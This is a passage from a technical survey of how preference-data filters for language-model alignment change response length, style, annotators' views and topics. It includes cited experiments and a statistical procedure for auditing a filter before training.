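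Deng and colleagues report the length of model outputs in iterative DPO, but not the length of the pairs that BeeS selected. In iterative DPO, a model repeatedly generates new responses and trains on the best and worst of five. Over three rounds, the base Llama model's average output length grew from 1,496 to 2,736 without BeeS, and from 1,624 to 2,565 when BeeS kept 5,000 of the 20,000 new pairs in each round. The filter didn't make the final outputs longer, but it also left fewer pairs to train on, which may have limited the growth.

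Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, measured how a similar filter affects response length. They trained one reward model on a version of UltraFeedback and, following Deng and colleagues' strategy, used its agreement with the labels to choose pairs. They then plotted the difference in tokens between chosen and rejected responses. The filter strongly favoured pairs whose chosen response was much longer. This happened in three versions of the dataset with different amounts of conflicting labels, though the researchers do not report the average difference in length.

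Their own method starts from pairs labelled on a single aspect of quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. It scores each pair with reward models for the other aspects and keeps the pairs with the largest total margin. Without a length correction, this filter also strongly favoured long chosen responses. The researchers therefore trained the reward models on a more even mix of pairs with longer and shorter chosen responses, and added a penalty for length. These changes reduced the filter's preference for long chosen responses.

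The correction also improved the length-controlled win rate. With 30% of the pairs kept, Llama-3.1-8B reached 26.11% with the correction, 23.34% with the single-reward filter and 19.56% with random selection.

A judge without length correction ranked the filters differently. On a score where 1 means a tie with a baseline model, the uncorrected version of Zhang and colleagues' method scored 1.26 with 40% of the pairs kept and 1.27 with 50%, while the corrected version scored 1.23 and 1.22. The researchers suggest that the judge rewarded longer answers. A developer who used only that judge could have concluded that correcting the filter made the data worse.

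### A length gap of 1,031 characters

The clearest numbers on length come from pairs built with implicit rewards. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* whether a DPO-trained model could improve further by labelling its own responses. The model generated sixteen responses to each prompt. The researchers used the response with the highest implicit reward as the chosen one and the response with the lowest as the rejected one, then ran DPO again on these pairs.

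In the first set of pairs, the chosen response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one, although the original UltraFeedback pairs the model had trained on were almost balanced in length. A length gap can arise because implicit rewards are summed over tokens, and pairing the highest- and lowest-reward responses out of sixteen widens it.

Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward before choosing the two responses:

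$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y;\alpha) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response in characters and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. They searched at random for the $\alpha$ that brought the average length gap closest to zero:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \Big|\, E\big[\,|y_c| - |y_r|\,\big] \Big|$$

The expectation is over the pairs built with that $\alpha$. The search gave $\alpha = 0.023$, which subtracts 2.3 points from the reward for every 100 characters, and the mean gap fell from 1,031 to −21. The penalty changes which of the sixteen responses enter a pair but removes no prompts. A developer can also choose $\alpha$ from the data alone, without training a model for each candidate value.

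The researchers then trained Zephyr-7B on the resulting pairs, either alone or in an equal mix with the original UltraFeedback pairs. Before this training, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.71%, or 12.69% when controlled for length.

| Training data | Penalty $\alpha$ | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs only | 0 | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
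| New pairs only | 0.023 | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| New pairs only | 0.046 | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |
| Half new, half original | 0 | 15.92% | 19.08% | 2,600 |
| Half new, half original | 0.023 | 19.03% | 17.67% | 1,848 |
| Half new, half original | 0.046 | 14.91% | 10.80% | 1,185 |

Without the penalty, training on the new pairs alone raised the raw win rate by almost 5 points but the length-controlled rate by less than 1. With the fitted penalty, both rates rose by more than 6 points. Adding original pairs without a penalty left outputs just as long, so the penalty was still needed. Doubling the penalty made outputs very short and removed most of the improvement.

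An average length gap near zero can hide opposite biases. If the chosen response were 500 characters longer on half of the prompts, such as coding questions, and 500 shorter on the rest, the average gap would be zero, but length would still predict the label within each group. Measuring the gap separately for each kind of prompt would reveal this. The penalty also treats a useful explanation and padding of the same length alike.

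Agreement with a strong judge may not reveal the problem. On 500 of the model's own response pairs, implicit rewards agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. If GPT-4o also prefers longer answers, some of this agreement could come from a shared bias toward length.

### Dividing the margin by the distance

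Two responses with a large reward margin often differ in many ways unrelated to quality. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) built pairs by always taking the chosen response from Gemma-2-9B and the rejected one from the weaker Mistral-7B. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-2-7B used more emoji and bold text, both of which are more common in Gemma's responses. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.43% to 8.99%.

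Their metric, the distance-calibrated reward margin, divides the margin by how much the responses differ overall:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward margin. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log probabilities under the model before training. A pair with a margin of 0.03 and a total distance of 400 scores higher than a pair with a margin of 0.04 and a total distance of 700, because it has more margin per unit of distance.

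With five responses per prompt, the usual method pairs the best with the worst. Huang and Goyal instead compare all pairs and choose the one with the highest DCRM. On responses written by Llama-3.2-1B itself, this choice lowered the average reward margin by 15%, the edit distance by 18% and the difference in log probability by 47%. The trained model's length-controlled win rate rose from 22.80% to 24.77%. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate rose only from 22.36% to 22.41%.

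Small differences alone are not useful. When the researchers removed the margin from the formula and selected the most similar pairs, Llama-2-7B's win rate was only 14.81%. When they removed the edit distance instead, the win rate was 24.04%, higher than with the full formula, so the evidence for each part of the denominator is mixed.

DCRM penalizes large length gaps regardless of which response is longer. If one response has 300 more tokens than the other, the edit distance is at least 300, so the pair needs a large margin to score well. But a set in which the chosen response is always 20 tokens longer would receive almost no penalty, even though length would predict every label.

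Huang and Goyal checked style but do not report the length gap in the training pairs. They asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs, choosing from a list that included helpfulness, tone and humour. They then calculated the share of named differences that concerned a relevant quality and favoured the chosen response. For Llama-3.2-1B's own responses, this share was 43.25% with best-against-worst pairs and 44.83% with DCRM. For Llama-2-7B's, it fell from 41.83% to 41.50%. With 600 named differences per dataset, changes this small could easily be due to chance.

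### Dropping ambiguous pairs

Other margin filters remove only a small part of the pool. *RMO* (Reward Margin Optimization; Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses such a filter, mixes large and small margins in every training batch, and adds a loss term that encourages larger margins.

The filter compares a base model with a proxy model, a copy trained on all the pairs. It first removes pairs whose margin is negative under the base model, meaning the model ranks them against the label, and even lower under the proxy, meaning training on the label made the disagreement worse. It then randomly drops many of the remaining pairs with a small absolute margin under the proxy, because their preference appears ambiguous. The printed formula for this second step gives small margins the highest chance of being kept, which is the opposite of what the text describes, so the sign is worth checking before implementing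 it.

Ru and colleagues tested the filter alone on 8,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data, and it removed about 6% of them. Length-controlled win rates against the model before DPO rose by 2.1 to 3.7 points on four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Raw win rates rose by 0.6 to 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.75 on each rate, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single result. On Llama-3.2-1B, performance peaked when the filter removed about 10% of pairs and declined when it removed more.

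They do not report the length or style of the kept pairs, although the margin they use depends directly on length. The margin is the summed log probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, with no reference model and no division by the number of tokens. If every token has a log probability of about −1, a chosen response of 150 tokens and a rejected one of 100 have a margin of −50. The first step can remove only pairs with negative margins, so it will tend to remove pairs whose chosen response is longer.

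The second step may instead discard many pairs as ambiguous simply because their responses are similar in length. Its threshold in the main experiments was a margin of 14, which corresponds to a length difference of 14 tokens at a log probability of −1 per token. Pairs with similar lengths are valuable for teaching a model about quality, because length gives it little help in predicting the label. Removing even 10% of the pool could discard a large share of them. Dividing each log probability by the number of tokens before computing the margin would make the filter much less dependent on length.

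## Filters that change whose views and which topics remain

Developers filter preference data on people's choices as well as on scores that a model calculates, such as loss, perplexity and reward margins. They may keep a pair only if several annotators chose the same response, or only if forum users gave the two answers different numbers of votes. Both rules can change the mix of views and topics in the kept set, even though neither depends on who the annotators are or what the prompt is about.

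### What an agreement filter removes

Suppose 80% of annotators belong to a larger group and 20% to a smaller one. The two groups prefer the same response in 900 of 1,000 pairs and opposite responses in the other 100, which we call contested pairs. Three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair, and we assume for now that they make no mistakes.

A filter that requires unanimity keeps all 900 uncontested pairs. It keeps a contested pair only if all three annotators come from the same group, which happens with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52%. When that happens, the three almost always come from the larger group.

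| Method | Contested pairs left | Labels on those pairs that match the larger group's view |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every annotator's label | 100 | 80% |
| Majority vote of three | 100 | 90% |
| Unanimous pairs only, three annotators | 52 | 98% |
| Unanimous pairs only, five annotators | 33 | 99.9% |

With three annotators, the filter keeps 952 pairs, and on average fewer than one of them records the smaller group's side of a contested question. Adding annotators makes this loss worse, even though it usually improves data. If some pairs have more annotators than others, the filter also favours pairs that fewer people judged, because a contested pair survives 68% of the time with two annotators and 33% with five.

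Some projects filter annotators by agreement instead of filtering pairs. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, lists low disagreement with other raters among the usual criteria for choosing workers. In the example, an annotator from the larger group matches the majority label on 99.6% of pairs and one from the smaller group on 93.6%. A 95% cut-off would therefore exclude the whole smaller group, including its labels on the 900 pairs where it agrees with everyone else. The paper also describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants because they fear losing pay, which removes the disagreement before any filter runs.

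### An experiment with five ways of handling disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how different ways of handling disagreement between raters affect a trained model. In the United States and Germany, 1,095 people each rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, using a five-point scale. This gave 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 responses came from a model without safety training and answered prompts about gender, many of them provocative. On average 3.1 people rated each response, and their ratings differed in about 85% of cases.

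The researchers built five versions of the toxicity data and used each to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the change in this score relative to the same models before training, pooled over all seven.

| Version of the data | How it treats disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
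| All ratings | Keeps every rater's judgement | −0.242 |
| Average | Takes the mean and rounds it to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | Takes the most frequent rating and breaks ties at random | −0.158 |
| Random selection | Takes one rater's judgement | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Keeps a response only if all raters gave it the same rating | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about six times as much as full consensus did, but the methods used different amounts of data. Keeping everything gave 5,475 toxicity ratings, while averaging, majority vote and random selection each left one label for each of the 1,761 responses. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that full consensus leaves fewer examples. If raters differed on 85% of responses, full consensus left about 260. Training on so little data could explain much of its weak result, and the study did not test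 a random subset of that size for comparison.

The comparison between averaging and majority vote is more informative because both use the same number of labels. Averaging reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority vote did. An average still reflects a dissenting rater, since ratings of 1, 1 and 4 have a majority of 1 but a mean of 2. Averaging also came close to the full version with a third as many labels, so the number of training examples can't be the only factor. Majority vote barely improved on a single rater, because ties are common with about three raters and five options, and a tie broken at random is little better than one rater's opinion.

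These results cover only one quality and prompts about one subject, and all seven models were "uncensored" versions with a lot of toxicity to remove. They are not evidence that keeping disagreement would help as much with other prompts, such as programming questions.

In a second experiment, Ali and colleagues compared two groups of raters at a time, training separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' judgements scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. These differences are small compared with a reduction of 0.242, but sample size can't explain them. A filter that removes one group's ratings more often than another's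 can therefore change the model's behaviour even if it removes few ratings overall.

Equal numbers from each group don't make it safe to discard disagreement. Agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was about the same among women as among men.

### Which annotators the majority label represents

Many datasets contain only one label per item, so developers who download them can't see where annotators disagreed. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well such labels represent individual annotators. They studied three text classification datasets, on hate speech, sentiment and emotion, so their results are evidence about preference data only by analogy. For each annotator, they calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of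 agreement corrected for chance, between that person's labels and the majority labels.

Many annotators showed low agreement with the majority. In the emotion data, 27 of 82 had a kappa below 0.3 for disgust. In the sentiment data, agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481. Some of these annotators may simply have been careless.

The sentiment data also included the annotators' self-reported race, gender and politics. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.27. The test also appears to use about 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators, so the p-value may be too low. The finding that majority labels fit many individuals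 badly is better supported than the finding about race.

### Variation within countries

Developers sometimes try to represent different views by recruiting annotators from several countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that most of the relevant variation lies within each country. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations.

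The researchers had chosen three of the four responses to express different values. Some sets ranged from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and others from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression. In all five countries the average person's choices were close to balanced, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. An agreement filter applied separately in each country would therefore still tend to remove the pairs in which values matter.

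The survey also showed that some values can be filtered out before annotators compare any answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 language models, almost all the English answers were secular and focused on self-expression. The range of values in those answers covered only 41% of the survey participants' preference scores. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model, as a developer might before asking annotators to choose, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. Asking a model to write four responses representing diverse values in a single reply raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

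If both responses in a pair express the same values, annotators with different values may well choose the same one for its clarity or accuracy. High agreement in a preference dataset can therefore come from pairs like these, so it is weak evidence that the annotators share values. Filtering for agreement then favours such pairs further.

Zhang and colleagues used the more varied sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. More than 2,500 of its sets of responses each have judgments from at least ten annotators. A developer could pick random groups of three or five from a set's annotators and see which comparisons an agreement filter would remove.

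### Separating error from legitimate disagreement

Agreement filters are useful because some disagreement is error. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish annotation errors, such as a misread instruction or a slip of the mouse, from differences that reflect ambiguity or personal values. They argue for preserving those differences as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*).

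Two of their examples come from MultiPref, a preference dataset. In one, the prompt asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One annotator preferred a response that said no, and another preferred one that called the question open. In the other, the prompt asks for five blue cocktails, and the annotators disagreed over whether the recipes should come with a chatty introduction. None of these preferences is a mistake, but a filter that requires unanimity would remove both pairs.

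Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets that found disagreement in more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. On these figures, at least three out of four pairs that a unanimity filter removed would involve something other than pure error.

Adding errors to the earlier example gives a sense of the exchange. Suppose each annotator has a 5% chance of marking the wrong response by accident. Relative to majority vote, requiring all three to agree removes about 181 of the 1,000 pairs:

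- About 6 are uncontested pairs with a wrong majority label.
- About 122 are uncontested pairs with a correct majority label and one accidental vote against it.
- About 53 are contested pairs.

Majority vote already corrects most accidental errors, so the stricter rule helps little. It would help more if the error rate were higher, or if each pair had only two annotators and therefore no majority when they disagreed.

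Distinguishing legitimate differences in preference from accidental errors requires each annotator's individual label, and preferably a reason. Xu and colleagues report that written reasons help but do not fully solve the problem. Asking the same person again would also help. An annotator with a 5% chance of mislabeling a pair by accident will do so twice only 0.25% of the time, while a considered preference should usually persist. Legitimate differences should also concentrate in certain topics or groups of people, whereas accidents should be scattered. Clustering alone isn't proof, though, because misunderstood instructions can also produce a pattern.

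Letting annotators record a tie also keeps indifference from being mistaken for a conflict of values. Without that option, people who see no difference between two responses have to pick one, and will split more or less at random.

Filters can also target error without using agreement. Ali and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving uniform ratings that suggested they weren't reading. These checks can still affect some groups, such as fast readers, more than others, but an attentive person with an unusual opinion will generally pass them.

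### Pairs built from forum votes

Some developers take preferences from existing behaviour. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, to train reward models. For each question, they sampled two replies with different scores and used the higher-scoring one as the chosen response. A reply's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the asker accepted it.

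This rule discards any question that has only one reply, or whose replies all have the same score. It removes what Wang and colleagues describe as a significant portion of the data, because most StackExchange questions have a single reply and many replies have no votes.

These figures don't break the loss down by subject, so we can only infer the likely effect on topics. Popular subjects attract more replies and votes, so their questions should survive more often. Suppose two topics have 1,000 questions each, and the number of replies per question follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3 in one topic and 1 in the other. About 80% of questions in the first topic and 26% in the second have at least two replies. Keeping only those questions raises the first topic's share of the data from 50% to 75%. Requiring the replies to have different scores would probably raise it further, because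 replies with few readers often tie at zero.

A question may have only one reply because few people could answer it or because the first answer settled the matter. The rule could therefore remove both highly specialised questions and simple factual ones, and over-represent questions on which several people had something to add. A loss filter can also remove a subject, as happened with difficult mathematical examples, but the cause there is the scoring model's weaknesses rather than the size and habits of a forum's audience.

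Wang and colleagues have some evidence that topic matters little for general preferences. They trained separate 7B reward models on programming questions, on mathematics questions and on everything else. The programming and mathematics models each scored 83.3% on RewardBench, the third model scored 85.7%, and a model trained on a mixture scored 84.4%. Sampling rare programming topics more often also made little difference. However, all of these models were trained on questions that had passed the two-reply rule, and the benchmarks measure general judgement, so we can't tell from this comparison how the questions that rule removed would have affected the models' judgement on those questions' own subjects.

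Requiring a clear win, such as a lead of at least ten votes, would further cut topics that get few votes, with mixed results on benchmarks. Models trained on pairs with a lead of 11 or more scored 5.3 points higher on RewardBench than models trained on pairs with a lead of 1 or 2, but 4.1 points lower on RM-Bench, another test of reward models.

The forum's own rules and habits also shape the data. Wang and colleagues found few very short replies and suspect that moderators removed those without substance. Longer replies also tended to get more votes. Both patterns leave fewer examples in which a short reply wins.

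Building pairs by correctness can also make the label correlate with length. Wang and colleagues examined test pairs on programming problems, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. In the pairs written by Claude 3 Haiku, correctness had a correlation of −0.62 with being the longer answer, so the shorter answer was usually right. For three other models the correlation was between −0.13 and 0.05. The researchers dropped the Claude 3 Haiku pairs from their evaluation. Training on pairs built this way would have taught a preference for short code if the answers came from Claude 3 Haiku, but almost no such preference if they came from one of the other models.

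### When a reward model overrules the voters

Wang and colleagues believed that forum votes were noisy, so they first removed pairs in which a 72B reward model scored the chosen reply below the rejected one. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% with Quora data, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% with StackExchange data.

They then trained models on the pairs that the filter had removed. For the group where the votes and the reward model disagreed most, the trained model was 15.8% accurate. Reversing all its judgements would raise that to 84.2%, about the same as a model trained on the kept pairs. The researchers conclude that the filter makes the data conform to the reward model's criteria. They now advise treating the contradictory votes as genuine human preferences.

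The first conclusion is sound, but the experiment doesn't establish the second. The removed pairs are by definition those whose labels contradict the reward model. Training on them therefore amounts to training on the reverse of the reward model's preferences, whether the voters were sincere, careless or wrong. The test does show that such a filter replaces the voters' judgments with the reward model's. That may improve the labels for questions with a correct answer, but for questions of taste it removes the votes of people who disagree with the model.

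### Language, toxicity and refusal filters

Simple content rules can have similar effects. In the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, 20.8% of the responses rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic, so removing everything rated toxic would remove about a fifth of the emotionally aware responses. Which responses are removed would also depend on who rated them, since men had about 18% lower odds than women of giving the same response a higher toxicity rating.

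As with the model identity check in the Olmo 3 data, the effect of filtering refusals depends on which response the filter checks. Suppose a dataset has 300 pairs in which a refusal is rightly chosen because the request is harmful, and 100 in which a refusal is rightly rejected because the request only sounds harmful. A rule that removes pairs whose chosen response contains a stock apology leaves only the 100, so refusals are always rejected in the remaining data. A rule that removes prompts with alarming words might remove mostly the 100, such as questions about weapons in a video game, so that refusals are almost always chosen. Either rule could pass a check of average quality, but counting chosen and rejected refusals would reveal the imbalance.

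A language filter whose classifier expects a single language could reject prompts that mix languages, even if both responses are good. For example, participants in India could take Zhang and colleagues' survey in Hindi or English, and people who use both may combine them in one message. There is evidence from web pages that language filters reject such text.

### Quality filters on web text

Research on pretraining data has documented in much more detail whose writing a filter removes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and web pages shared on Reddit from ordinary web text. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools to census data by ZIP code.

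The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Subject and style also strongly affected the score. In a regression on 10,000 opinion articles, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and one about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and each doubling of length raised it by 9.

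The filter's scores did not match other measures of quality, including literary awards and the factual reliability of news sources. The study is limited because the schools all used the same website template and a ZIP code describes a neighbourhood rather than an author. Wealthier schools may also have more teachers to edit articles, so the filter may have been responding partly to editing.

*AboutMe* followed up this work on a larger scale. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creator, and extracted the creator's interests, location and, for individuals, social roles such as teacher or artist from these pages. They then applied ten filters to a sample page from each site. Six screened for quality, including new versions of the GPT-3 classifier and CCNet's Wikipedia perplexity score, and four identified English. The table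 shows the share of pages removed by the quality rules that DeepMind developed for its Gopher model. These rules cover length, repetition, symbols and common words.

| Grouping | Removed least | Removed most |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law: 19% | Fashion: 47% |
| Creator's role | Counsellor: 16% | Jewellery designer: 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe: 26% | Eastern Asia: 31% |

By the keep-rate identity, these rules multiply the ratio of legal pages to fashion pages by about 1.5. The corresponding factor for Northern Europe and Eastern Asia is only 1.07. Some of that smaller difference could come from topic, if sites from one region are more often shops.

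The most heavily filtered topics suggest that the imbalance is unintentional. Lucy and colleagues read fashion and shopping pages with low English scores and found mostly product names and specifications. The original pages had probably relied on images, so filters that score only text remove pages by people whose work is visual. The language filters also removed some English writing from countries where English is not the main language, because they treat each page as containing only one language.

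### What carries over to preference pairs

These studies show that a filter with no rule about people or subjects can still select strongly on both. Their numbers don't transfer to preference data, because a pretraining filter evaluates one document at a time, and the documents have no preference label. Such a filter can change which topics are common, but unlike a filter on pairs, it can't make a style predict the label. The same quality classifier, applied only to chosen responses, would make formal writing predict the label.

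People wrote the school newspapers and most of the websites, whereas language models write most of the responses in current preference data. A classifier's social preferences would therefore act mainly through the prompts, which people often write. A student's short, informal question in the first person has several of the features that lowered the scores of school newspaper articles. A prompt filter trained on edited text would plausibly remove such questions more often, but the school study didn't test prompts.

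Losing a group could also matter more in preference data. A web crawl contains billions of pages, so a topic that loses half its pages may still have plenty. A preference dataset may have only 50 pairs on a topic, or three annotators from a region, and a filter that keeps a tenth of the pool could leave five of those pairs and none of those annotators.

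## Auditing a filter before training

A developer can find losses like these before training by comparing the kept pairs, the removed pairs and random subsets of the pool, one feature at a time. This audit is mostly counting, so it usually takes far less work than finding the problem in a finished model.

### The procedure

1. **Freeze the pool.** Save a fixed copy with an identifier for every pair. If the developer built pairs from several responses per prompt, save the unused responses too. Note any filtering that the data supplier did before delivery.
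2. **Log every score and decision.** Record each pair's score, the version of the scoring model, the threshold and the outcome. If several rules run in sequence, test every pair against every rule. Otherwise a pair that breaks two rules counts only against the first.
3. **Draw random controls.** Take at least 200 random subsets of the pool, each the size of the kept set. No model has to train on them, so they cost almost nothing.
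4. **List the features to check** before looking at the kept set.
5. **Compare the kept set, the removed set and the controls** on each feature, both overall and within each topic.
6. **Repeat the comparison at several keep fractions**, for example from 10% to 90%. A shift that grows steadily as the filter gets stricter is unlikely to be an accident of one threshold.

The removed set is most useful when a filter is lenient. If a filter keeps a fraction $k$ of the pool, the kept set differs from the pool by $(1-k)$ times the difference between the kept and removed sets. If it keeps 90%, a 1-point difference between the kept set and the pool means a 10-point difference between the kept and removed sets.

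A second set of controls can separate the effect of topics from other effects. Each of these subsets is drawn at random within each topic, with as many pairs per topic as the filter kept. If the kept set has more long chosen responses than the ordinary controls but about as many as the topic-matched ones, the filter changed length only by changing the mix of topics. Another control selects pairs by a suspected feature alone, as Qi and colleagues did when they selected the longest tenth of their pairs, but comparing its benchmark results takes an extra training run.

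### Features and measurement errors

| Feature | What to count | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Length gap | Pairs whose chosen response is shorter, equal or longer; mean and median gap | Including earlier turns of the conversation |
| Formatting | Lists, headings and bold text in each response | Reading symbols in code as formatting |
| Refusals | Pairs in which only the chosen response refuses, and pairs in which only the rejected one does | Matching "sorry" or "I can't" in ordinary sentences |
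| Hedging | The same two counts for phrases such as "it depends" | Ignoring whether the question was uncertain |
| Topic | Pairs per topic, including topics with none left | Using categories so broad that rare tasks disappear |
| Source model | Wins and losses of each model | Counting only chosen responses |
| Language | Language of the prompt and of each response | Assuming that each text has one language |
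| Annotator group | Labels from each group, especially on contested pairs | Checking only each group's overall share |

A faulty detector can make a feature look harmless. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured several features of Anthropic's dialogue data. They found refusals in 72–73% of both chosen and rejected texts and concluded that refusals do not introduce strong bias. That rate is suspiciously high, and the text lengths may explain why. Chosen and rejected texts averaged 956 and 940 characters, nearly three times the length implied by Park and colleagues' token counts for the same data.

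The measurements probably covered whole conversations, which are mostly identical within each preference pair. If so, an apology in an earlier turn would count as a refusal in both texts. The shared text would also shrink the relative length gap, which is 1.7% in these figures and 5% in Park and colleagues'. Reading 50 texts that the detector flagged and 50 that it did not would expose such errors.

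Counting formatting requires similar care. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a dataset of human-labelled pairs, leaves out code blocks when it counts formatting in programming answers, because the # sign that marks a heading has other meanings in code.

Features that predict little on their own may predict more together. Oprea and Bâra found that length, refusals and similarity to the prompt each had weak effects, yet adding these features and a toxicity score to their best reward model raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.84. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. An audit can apply this idea by training a small model to predict the label from the listed features alone, once on a random control and once on the kept set. If the AUC on held-out pairs is higher for the kept set, the filter has made surface features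 more informative about the label.

### Three statistics

The standardised difference measures how far the filter moved a feature, in units of the feature's ordinary variation:

$$d = \frac{\bar f_{\text{kept}} - \bar f_{\text{pool}}}{s_{\text{pool}}}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the feature's average and $s_{\text{pool}}$ is its standard deviation in the pool. For a yes-or-no feature with share $p$ in the pool, $s_{\text{pool}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the chosen response is longer in 55% of the pool and 67% of the kept set, $d = 0.12/0.497 = 0.24$. Because $d$ has the same units for every feature, a developer can rank length, toxicity and topic in one list.

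The bias ratio that Dharmasiri and colleagues used for images also works for pairs, if each response counts as one example:

$$\text{bias ratio} = \frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{chosen})}{P(\text{feature})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the feature doesn't predict the label, and 2 means that it occurs only in chosen responses. Suppose that 30% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in the pool contain a bulleted list. Lists then occur in 25% of all responses, and the ratio is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2. If the figures in the kept set are 18% and 6%, the ratio is 0.18/0.12 = 1.5. The filter has roughly halved the share of responses that contain a list but made a list a better predictor of the label.

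The z-statistic shows whether a link between a feature and a label is larger than chance would produce. Gardner and colleagues introduced it as a measure of bias in language datasets, and Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, give it in this form:

$$z = \frac{\hat p(\text{label} \mid \text{feature}) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

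Here $n$ is the number of examples with the feature, $\hat p$ is the share of them with the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the feature carried no information about the label. Wu and colleagues applied this statistic to single words, word pairs, sentence length, word overlap, and the predictions of a model that saw only one of the two sentences in each example. For preference pairs, $n$ is the number of pairs in which only one response has the feature, and $p_0$ is one half. If 400 pairs have a list in only one response, and the response with the list is chosen in 240 of them, then $z = (0.6 - 0.5)/0.025 = 4$.

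Because $z$ grows with the square root of $n$, it can mislead an auditor. The same 60% gives a $z$ of 4 with 400 pairs and 20 with 10,000, and discarding 90% of the pairs at random cuts $z$ by about two thirds without weakening the correlation. A fall in $z$ after filtering is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the random controls.

The statistic also assumes that no single feature should carry information about the label, which is too strict for preferences because people can have good reasons to prefer a list. An auditor can isolate the filter's effect by replacing $p_0$ with the pool's share and multiplying the denominator by the square root of the proportion of such pairs that the filter removed. The denominator needs this correction because the kept set is part of the pool.

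### Chance differences and small kept sets

An audit of many features will probably find some significant differences even if the filter is random. With 40 independent features and a 5% significance level, two would show a significant difference on average, and the chance that at least one does is 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required $z$ from 1.96 to 3.23.

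Random controls give a better threshold when features are correlated, as length and the number of lists are. For each control, the auditor records the largest absolute standardised difference across all the features. A difference in the kept set is strong evidence of a selection shift if its absolute value exceeds this maximum in at least 95% of the controls.

The next table shows how much the size of the kept set matters. It assumes 40 independent features that each occur in half of the pool, and a filter that keeps a random 10%.

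| Pairs kept | Standard error for one feature | Largest difference among 40 features (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 points | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |

If a filter keeps 100 pairs, half of all random subsets of that size would have at least one feature whose share differs from its share in the pool by 11 percentage points or more. The gaps are larger when several pairs share a prompt or an annotator, because those pairs resemble each other. Random control subsets should then be drawn by sampling whole prompts or whole annotators instead of individual pairs.

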